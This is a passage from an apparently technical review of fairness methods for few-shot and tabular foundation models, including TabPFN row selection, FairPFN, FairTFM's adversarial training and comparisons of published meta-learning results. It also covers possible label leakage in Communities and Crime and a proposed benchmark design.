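The simplest of the three methods is to give the model the same number of rows from each group. Another, *correlation removal*, changes each feature so that it no longer correlates with the group. The third keeps only rows from which it is hard to guess the person's group, in the hope that the model can't learn to rely on group membership.

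For this third method, Kenfack and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data. Half of it trains a classifier that predicts each person's group, and the other half measures the classifier's errors. If p is the predicted probability that someone belongs to group 1, the error is 1 − p for members of group 1 and p for everyone else. Let τ be the value that 95% of these errors don't exceed. The method keeps a row only if both groups remain plausible, meaning that

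$$1-\tau \le p \le \tau$$

For example, with τ = 0.9, the method drops every row whose group the classifier predicts with more than 90% confidence. By this formula, raising the coverage target above 95% increases τ and keeps more rows, although Kenfack and colleagues describe the opposite effect.

Here are their results with TabPFN on two datasets where the initial gaps were large. One task is to predict income in Alabama, and the other is to predict whether a celebrity photograph is labelled "attractive". The groups in both are men and women, and gaps are in percentage points.

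| | Income: accuracy | Income: parity gap | Income: true-positive gap | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: parity gap | Photographs: true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 80.8% | 14.2 | 5.5 | 80.6% | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| Balanced groups | 81.0% | 14.1 | 5.4 | 80.5% | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Correlation removal | 81.4% | 26.8 | 27.4 | 80.5% | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Uncertain rows | 80.1% | 8.9 | 3.3 | 79.9% | 10.0 | 3.5 |

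Choosing uncertain rows worked best and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other six datasets, it reduced the parity gap by at most 1.5 points. When the task was to predict public health insurance, it made both gaps larger and lowered accuracy by 3 points. Balancing the groups hardly helped anywhere, so unequal group sizes were probably not the main cause of the gaps.

Correlation removal nearly doubled the parity gap on the income task because it let the model identify each person's group. Suppose men have 0.6 more years of education than women on average, and half of the people are men. The method subtracts 0.3 from every man's years and adds 0.3 to every woman's. The averages now match, but 12 years of education becomes 11.7 for a man and 12.3 for a woman. If the original values are whole numbers, everyone's sex can be read from the decimal. After the transformation, TabPFN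 could predict sex in the income data with 100% accuracy, up from 77%. When Kenfack and colleagues transformed the labelled rows but not the test rows, the accuracy of predicting sex fell to 54% and the income predictions became fairer.

A county with ten cases has too few rows to drop any. Choosing rows whose group is uncertain also requires a classifier that predicts the group, and the income experiment used about 4,450 people with recorded sex to train and calibrate it.

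### FairPFN removes the effect of the group

The alternative is to change the pretraining. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) aims for *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to the other group. This is a causal notion, unlike demographic parity and equalized odds.

Testing whether group membership influences a prediction normally requires knowing how the group affects everything else. In synthetic data, the researchers know this because they built the causal network. For each table, they generate the labels twice with the same random numbers, first normally and then with every effect of the group removed. Suppose a score of at least 5 gives a positive label, and the score is a person's merit plus 2 points if they belong to group 1. A member of group 1 with a merit of 4 is positive in the first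 version and negative in the second. FairPFN receives labelled rows from the first version, but its loss compares its predictions with labels from the second. After training on about 1.5 million such causal networks, it applies the same correction to real tables, where nobody knows the true causes.

On 600 synthetic datasets with 100 to 10,000 rows, FairPFN kept the average effect of group membership on its predictions within about 20 percentage points of zero. The largest errors came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 rows, which contained too little evidence about causes. On the Adult and law-school data, the average effect was below 1 percentage point, though this figure depends on causal diagrams the researchers assumed.

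FairPFN handles a single sensitive attribute with two groups, and it assumes that nothing else in the data influences group membership. When Robertson and colleagues broke this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. A county using it would have no warning that this had happened.

If the assumption holds, counterfactual fairness also implies demographic parity, because a prediction that depends only on causes unrelated to the group has the same distribution in both groups. It doesn't imply equalized odds, since the true labels still include the group's effect.

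### FairTFM hides the group

FairTFM, which *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* introduced in August 2026, builds statistical fairness into pretraining. Any column of a synthetic table can play the part of race or sex, so the researchers need no real data about people. One step of pretraining works as follows:

1. Draw a synthetic table with 150 rows, six features and a yes-or-no label.
2. Take out one feature at random and make it the sensitive attribute s. If it is a continuous number, cut it into groups of random sizes.
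3. Divide the rows into a support set and a query set, and hide the labels and groups of the query rows.
4. Feed everything through a shared transformer with two outputs, one predicting each query row's label and the other its group.
5. Train the second output to predict the group as well as it can, and the shared transformer to make that prediction harder.

The last step uses a *gradient reversal layer*, which sits between the transformer and the second output and multiplies the gradient by −1 on its way back. The loss is the sum of two cross-entropies:

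$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\,\text{CE}(\hat s, s)$$

Taken literally, minimising this would make the group easier to predict. But because of the reversal, the shared weights φ follow

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\big(\nabla_\phi \text{CE}(\hat y, y) - \lambda \nabla_\phi \text{CE}(\hat s, s)\big)$$

where η is the step size. Suppose raising one shared weight would improve both predictions, with a gradient of −0.2 for the label and −0.3 for the group. At λ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.017, because the label matters more. At λ = 0.7 it falls by 0.001, and at λ = 25 it falls by 0.73.

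LAFTR also trains an encoder against an adversary, but for one dataset and one sensitive attribute. FairTFM has to hide a different attribute in every table, which it identifies from the groups marked in the support set. For example, a county marks race in its labelled rows but doesn't need to know the race of new defendants.

#### Results on 132 tasks

The researchers tested FairTFM on the 120 census tasks and on 12 tasks from six other sources, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The results are averages over the census tasks, with gaps in percentage points. The equalized-odds gap here is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

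| | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |

FairTFM's fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of TabPFN-2.5, the strongest tabular foundation model in the analysis, but its accuracy was 5% to 11% lower, a drop of 4 to 8 percentage points. The researchers report an accuracy loss of 2% to 11%, where the 2% comes from a comparison with XGBoost.

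FairPFN had the smallest demographic parity gap even though it wasn't designed for that measure, which fits the link between the measure and the model's assumption. At λ = 10, FairTFM was more accurate than FairPFN and had smaller equalized-odds and true-positive gaps. The two models also differ in size and synthetic data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their fairness goals.

On the 12 other tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had a parity gap of 4.9 points and 75.2% accuracy, compared with 9.7 points and 79.3% for TabPFN-2.5. With λ = 25, the parity gap fell to 1.1 points and accuracy to 70.8%. The equalized-odds results for these tasks need checking. They are identical to the true-positive gaps for every version of FairTFM, which could happen only if the false-positive gap never exceeded the true-positive gap on any task.

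The most informative comparison is with nanoTabPFN, the simplified version of TabPFN on which FairTFM is based. The researchers trained nanoTabPFN in the same way as FairTFM but without the fairness components, and tracked both models on ten tasks. With λ = 0.7, FairTFM had very similar accuracy to nanoTabPFN and consistently smaller gaps. The fairness components therefore help, and much of the accuracy lost relative to TabPFN-2.5 probably comes from the simpler network.

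FairTFM also had smaller gaps on the 12 tasks than XGBoost trained with explicit fairness constraints, whose best parity gap was 6.2 points at 77.7% accuracy. But those constraints don't seem to have worked properly, because the parity gap was 6.8 points when they allowed a violation of 0.01 and 6.6 points when they allowed 0.90, a limit so loose that it barely constrains the model. In separate tests on income in Alabama, constrained models did better than FairTFM on equalized odds and equal opportunity when the groups were defined by age.

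### What hiding the group costs

FairTFM's second output doesn't receive the true label, so training discourages the network from revealing the group across the whole population, which corresponds to demographic parity. Yet the researchers define a fair representation as one that hides the group *within each outcome class*, which corresponds to equalized odds. When base rates differ, no useful prediction can satisfy both measures, as the first section showed, and neither can a useful representation. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that a representation hiding the group in both ways can't help to tell positives from negatives.

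Parity alone also forces a predictor to make errors when the groups' base rates differ. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the two groups' combined error, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) explains that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more. With base rates of 40% and 60%, the minimum is 10%, which was the error rate in both groups when the perfect predictor in the first section had to accept 50 people from each.

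FairTFM was able to reduce all three gaps at once because it brought none of them to zero. Part of the reduction may come from weaker predictions, since a model that separates positives from negatives less well tends to have smaller gaps of every kind. On the census tasks, FairTFM's average AUC was 0.75 at λ = 0.7 and 0.73 at λ = 25, compared with 0.80 for TabPFN-2.5. The comparison with nanoTabPFN suggests that weaker predictions don't fully explain the smaller gaps at λ = 0.7.

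The researchers also tested how well a separate classifier could predict the sensitive attribute from FairTFM's representation. On the Alabama income task, its AUC was 0.54 at λ = 25, close to guessing, compared with 0.75 from nanoTabPFN's representation and 0.78 from the original features. At λ = 0.7, the AUC for predicting income was 0.81, compared with 0.83 from the original features.

### A small network and a fixed λ

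*nanoTabPFN* (2025) presents the network as an educational tool with fewer than 500 lines of code and acknowledges that its missing features limit its performance. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) counts 3.7 million weights in a six-layer version, which has as many layers as FairTFM. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million weights and accepts up to a million rows. FairTFM's developers expect larger networks to perform better but haven't tested this.

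Prior Labs has improved TabPFN-3.5's predictions on "grouped" data, where the test rows come from a hospital or country that is missing from the labelled rows. This could help a county that borrows other counties' data. But the benchmarks measure predictive performance, and a model that predicts well for a new hospital can still treat its male and female patients differently.

FairTFM's λ is set during pretraining, so a county can't adjust it as it can adjust γ when fine-tuning with Fair-MAML. The county has to choose among models already pretrained with different values of λ. It can't tell from the average results which λ will bring its own gap below 5 points, and ten cases are too few to find out.

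### Has anyone tested this with ten labelled rows?

None of these studies tested a model with very little labelled data. FairTFM's census tasks have between 3,500 and 12,000 rows, and the model reads 80% of each task's rows as labelled examples. The smallest support set is therefore about 2,800 people, even though the pretraining tables had only 150 rows.

Kenfack and colleagues tested TabPFN with as few as 100 labelled rows. Accuracy was much lower than with thousands of rows, while unfairness was slightly lower and levelled off above about 700 rows. In Liu and colleagues' results on the Bank dataset, unfairness was instead higher with fewer rows. TabPFN's average equalized-odds gap was about 12 points with up to 5,000 rows, but 49 points with 500 unbiased rows, with 99% accuracy in both cases. Some of that increase may be noise.

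There is a specific reason to doubt that FairTFM would work with ten rows. It doesn't know what the columns mean, so it can't know in advance that a postcode may reveal race. It has to discover this from the support set. If a feature and the group are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n people has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1):

| Labelled rows | Typical correlation by chance |
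|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 2,800 | 0.02 |

With ten rows, a feature that has a correlation of 0.3 with race looks no different from one unrelated to race. The model might hide useful information and leave the feature that reveals race visible. If all ten defendants belong to the same group, the rows contain no evidence about which features to hide.

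## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Much of the evidence that ten or twenty examples can be enough for a fair and accurate model comes from three datasets: Adult, Communities and Crime, and Bank Marketing. Zhao and colleagues tested PDFM on all three in 2020. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reran PDFM and several other methods on the same datasets to compare them with FEAST. The two papers report different results for the methods they both tested.

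### The same methods in two papers

Each cell gives accuracy and then the demographic-parity gap with 5 shots. Fair-MAML uses its demographic-parity penalty.

| | PDFM paper (2020) | FEAST paper (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: MAML | 82.1% / 0.227 | 80.1% / 0.473 |
| Adult: masked MAML | 79.9% / 0.157 | 82.6% / 0.447 |
| Adult: Fair-MAML | 82.8% / 0.159 | 81.4% / 0.313 |
| Adult: PDFM | 78.2% / 0.026 | 81.5% / 0.261 |
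| Crime: MAML | 98.4% / 0.450 | 71.8% / 0.558 |
| Crime: masked MAML | 85.8% / 0.322 | 71.1% / 0.359 |
| Crime: Fair-MAML | 95.1% / 0.442 | 74.1% / 0.385 |
| Crime: PDFM | 79.0% / 0.200 | 72.2% / 0.402 |

On Adult, accuracies in the rerun are within about 3 points of the 2020 results, but PDFM's gap is ten times as large and the other gaps are two to three times as large. On Communities and Crime, MAML's accuracy differs by 27 points between the two. PDFM had by far the smallest gap on that dataset in 2020, but in the rerun it came third of these four, behind masked MAML. On Bank Marketing, PDFM's lead over plain MAML shrank from about 10 points to less than half a point.

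Zhao and colleagues' 5-shot models did better than those in the rerun, and different meanings of K can't explain the gap. If their models had five examples in total, as the paper implies, rather than the rerun's ten, they should have done worse.

The fairness measure is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues measure the gap between groups in average scores rather than in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.9, everyone in the other scores 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. The model accepts everyone, so the gap in decisions is zero, but the average scores differ by 30 points. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the model accepts only the first group, so the gap is 100 points in decisions but only 20 in scores. If Zhao and colleagues compared decisions, the same model could look fair in one paper and unfair in the other.

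PDFM's settings may also differ. Zhao and colleagues' paper doesn't give their limit c, so anyone working from it has to guess. A looser limit would make PDFM more accurate and less fair, as it was in the rerun on Adult and Bank Marketing. On Communities and Crime, the rerun was both less accurate and less fair, so something else must have changed. Both teams have published their code, so it would be possible to calculate both measures from the same predictions and see how much the choice of measure affects the results.

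### Why was MAML almost perfect on Communities and Crime?

Zhao and colleagues report accuracies of 98.4% to 99.6% for MAML, which are implausibly high for predicting crime from census data and a few examples. On the same problem, Slack and colleagues reached only 69% and 64% with Fair-MAML.

One possible explanation is *label leakage*, which means that the inputs give away the answer. The UCI Machine Learning Repository has two versions of the dataset. *Communities and Crime* (2009) has 1,994 rows, and its only crime variable is the violent crime rate, from which researchers make the label. *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011) has 2,215 rows and 18 crime variables. Four of these, the rates of murder, rape, robbery and assault, add up to the violent crime rate. The repository warns users not to predict total crime from such subtotals. Zhao and colleagues list 2,216 communities, so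 they probably started from this larger version.

The repository's statistics give an idea of how much the subtotals would help. If two variables follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, then knowing whether one is in its top half lets you guess the same about the other with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The census variable most closely related to violent crime is the percentage of children born to parents who never married. Its correlation of 0.74 would give an accuracy of about 76% by this formula. The assault rate has a correlation of 0.95 and would give 89%. An accuracy of 98.4% would require a correlation of 0.999, which a model could approach by adding up the four crime rates. These figures are rough because real crime rates don't follow a bell curve and the label depends on the state. Still, 98.4% looks too high for a model predicting from census data,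 while the rerun's 71% to 74% looks plausible.

This is only an inference, and one result doesn't fit it. If the crime rates were among the inputs, masked MAML, which lacks only the sensitive attribute, would have had them too, yet its accuracy was only about 86%. A yes-or-no column about race is very unlikely to add 13 points when the assault rate is already an input. Perhaps the masked version also lacked other columns, or the sensitive-attribute column somehow revealed the label.

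Wang and colleagues probably used data without the crime rates. They list 98 features, which matches the number of numerical census columns before the police data in the larger file.

Small states could cause a different kind of leak. The larger file covers 47 states and the District of Columbia, with 279 communities in California but only one each in Delaware, Kansas and the District. A 15-shot support set with two classes needs 30 communities, and 25 of these 48 places have 30 or fewer. Zhao and colleagues still used 46 tasks. Unless they made exceptions for small states, some communities must have appeared more than once. If a community was in both the support set and the query set, the model was tested on an example it had been fine-tuned on.

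The larger file is also missing the violent crime rate for 221 communities, many of them in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. Researchers have to drop these communities or fill in a value, and filling in zero would label them all as low-crime. Dropping them leaves 1,994 communities, the same number as in the smaller version.

### Do the tasks resemble new places?

Ding and colleagues found that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used the Adult dataset. They criticise its income threshold of $50,000, which was high in 1994, when the median income was $26,000. Predicting that no woman earns more than $50,000 is correct for 89% of the women in the dataset. Logistic regression is 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, but 85% overall, whereas in most applications models are less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

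Splitting Adult by country worsens the shortage of positive examples. About 90% of the people in the dataset were born in the United States. If the United States is one of the 34 tasks, the other 33 share about 5,000 people, or roughly 150 each. A third of the people in Adult are women, so a typical country would have only five or six women with a positive label. That is far too few to measure a true positive rate, even before some of them go into the support set.

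The data for the countries also come from one survey, with the same questions and definition of income. By contrast, a county that adopts a risk tool may record prior offences differently from its neighbours or follow defendants for a different length of time. The comparisons on the three datasets do not test for such differences.

The Bank Marketing tasks are even more alike. If a test task covers clients called on Tuesdays in May, the training tasks may well include clients called on Mondays in May during the same campaign.

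The accuracies on Bank Marketing also suggest that the query sets don't have the same class proportions as the bank's clients. About one client in nine took out a deposit, so always predicting "no" would be right 89% of the time on randomly chosen clients. Both papers report accuracies of around 60%, which makes sense if the query sets contained similar numbers of both classes. If so, the reported demographic-parity gaps can differ from those among the bank's clients, as they can with balanced support sets.

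### What the averages hide

Wang and colleagues drew their 500 test tasks from only six countries, eight states or five groups of dates. If one method's advantage over another varies between countries with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average advantage over six countries has a standard error of about 4 points, however many tasks they draw. Wang and colleagues' table has no confidence intervals, and FEAST's lead of less than a point on Adult could easily be chance. Its lead of 14 to 15 points on Communities and Crime is much harder to explain by chance.

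An average can also meet a fairness limit when some places don't. *FEED* (2024), which proposes a fair meta-learning method for unseen kinds of data, gives results for police stops in five areas of New York. IRM, one of the comparison methods, had an average demographic-parity gap of 3.9 points, which would meet a 5-point limit, but its gap was 8.1 points in one area and 1.4 in another. With ordinary training, the average was 7.7 points and the worst area had 11.8.

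Small query sets also hide differences between methods, because noise inflates the measured absolute gaps. With ten people per group, a model with a real gap of 10 points would have an average measured gap of about 20 points, only 2 points more than a perfectly fair model.

Comparisons are also misleading when the methods differ in accuracy, because making predictions worse can shrink the gap. Replacing a random share r of a model's decisions with coin flips shrinks the gap to (1 − r) times its old size and moves accuracy towards 50%. In Zhao and colleagues' 5-shot results on Communities and Crime, replacing 40% of MAML's decisions with coin flips would lower its accuracy to PDFM's 79.0% and its gap from 0.450 to 0.270, compared with PDFM's 0.200. Coin flips could therefore achieve 18 of the 25 points by which PDFM reduces the gap. On Adult, matching PDFM's accuracy this way would lower MAML's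 gap only from 0.227 to 0.199, so PDFM's gap of 0.026 there is a much bigger improvement, if it is real.

#### Were the baselines strong enough?

Slack and colleagues' pretrained network did best with a fine-tuning step size of 0.1, the largest of the four they tried. The largest step size also worked best in their experiment on artificial points. A larger step might have worked better still, so the pretrained network may be stronger than their results suggest.

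Wang and colleagues' rerun includes a similar baseline, a single model trained on the pooled training data with a fairness constraint but without meta-learning. This pooled model was more accurate than Fair-MAML trained with the demographic-parity penalty in five of six settings (three datasets, with 5 and 10 shots). Fair-MAML always had the smaller demographic-parity gap, by between 0.5 and 7 points, but the pooled model had the smaller equalized-odds gap in three of the six settings. On Communities and Crime with 5 shots, the pooled model was fairer and more accurate than PDFM. These results are weak support for meta-learning, since the pooled model is much simpler to train.

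Even with identical code and data preparation, three datasets would be too few to rank the methods. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven well-known fairness methods and a baseline on 44 tabular datasets, which were combined with different sensitive attributes to give 136 scenarios and 5,440 trained models. No method was consistently best, and rankings varied considerably between scenarios. In many cases, a fairness method's scores differed from those of plain logistic regression by at most 0.01. Properties of the dataset partly predicted a method's success. How easily the other features reveal the sensitive attribute mattered for every method, while differences in base rates mattered a lot for some and hardly at all for others. These were not few-shot methods, but there is no obvious reason why rankings should be more stable with ten examples.

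### A better test

The newer census data would be a good starting point. Ding and colleagues provide data for all 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, or 255 datasets for each prediction problem. The 2018 income data cover 1.66 million people, about 33,000 per place, which is enough for a support set of ten and a very large query set. Measuring a difference between two rates near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 770 people per group. For equal opportunity, all 770 must have a positive label, and some racial groups in some states have too few such people.

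Researchers could train on 30 states and hold out the other 20. A large set of tasks may still cover few states. The 120 census tasks in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, for example, come from only eight. The problems also need to be ones where a model can do better than guessing the more common answer every time. In one census problem, the model predicts whether a young adult still lives at last year's address. That guess is right 73.6% of the time, and logistic regression reaches 73.7%. On such a problem, a method can reach near-perfect parity with almost no loss of accuracy by giving everyone the same answer.

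Tasks based on states in census data correspond to real places, but all their data come from the same survey. A second set of tasks should therefore come from organisations that collected their own data, such as separate hospitals or court systems.

To find out why a method fails, researchers also need tasks in which only one thing changes. They can create such tasks by resampling real data, as Asiaee and Aryan did, but synthetic data allow more control. For example, *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on privacy-protected data, uses the BiasOnDemand generator, which can set group imbalance and label bias to known levels.

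Researchers should compare every meta-learning method with at least three simpler alternatives: a model trained only on the local examples, a pooled model without local adaptation, and the pooled model after fine-tuning. Such experiments are feasible, since *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) trained both MAML and a shared model on the newer census data, using small networks with one hidden layer. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using validation states that are separate from the held-out states.

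The results should show each method's gap at several fixed levels of accuracy, with a confidence interval for every state. The worst state deserves attention, but its gap should be read with its interval, because even if 20 models are perfectly fair, one of their 95% intervals will exclude zero on average. Researchers should also repeat the test with many support sets from each state, because a county gets only one and can't choose a lucky draw. If the fine-tuned pooled model is as fair as the meta-learned one at the same accuracy, a county has no reason to prefer meta-learning.
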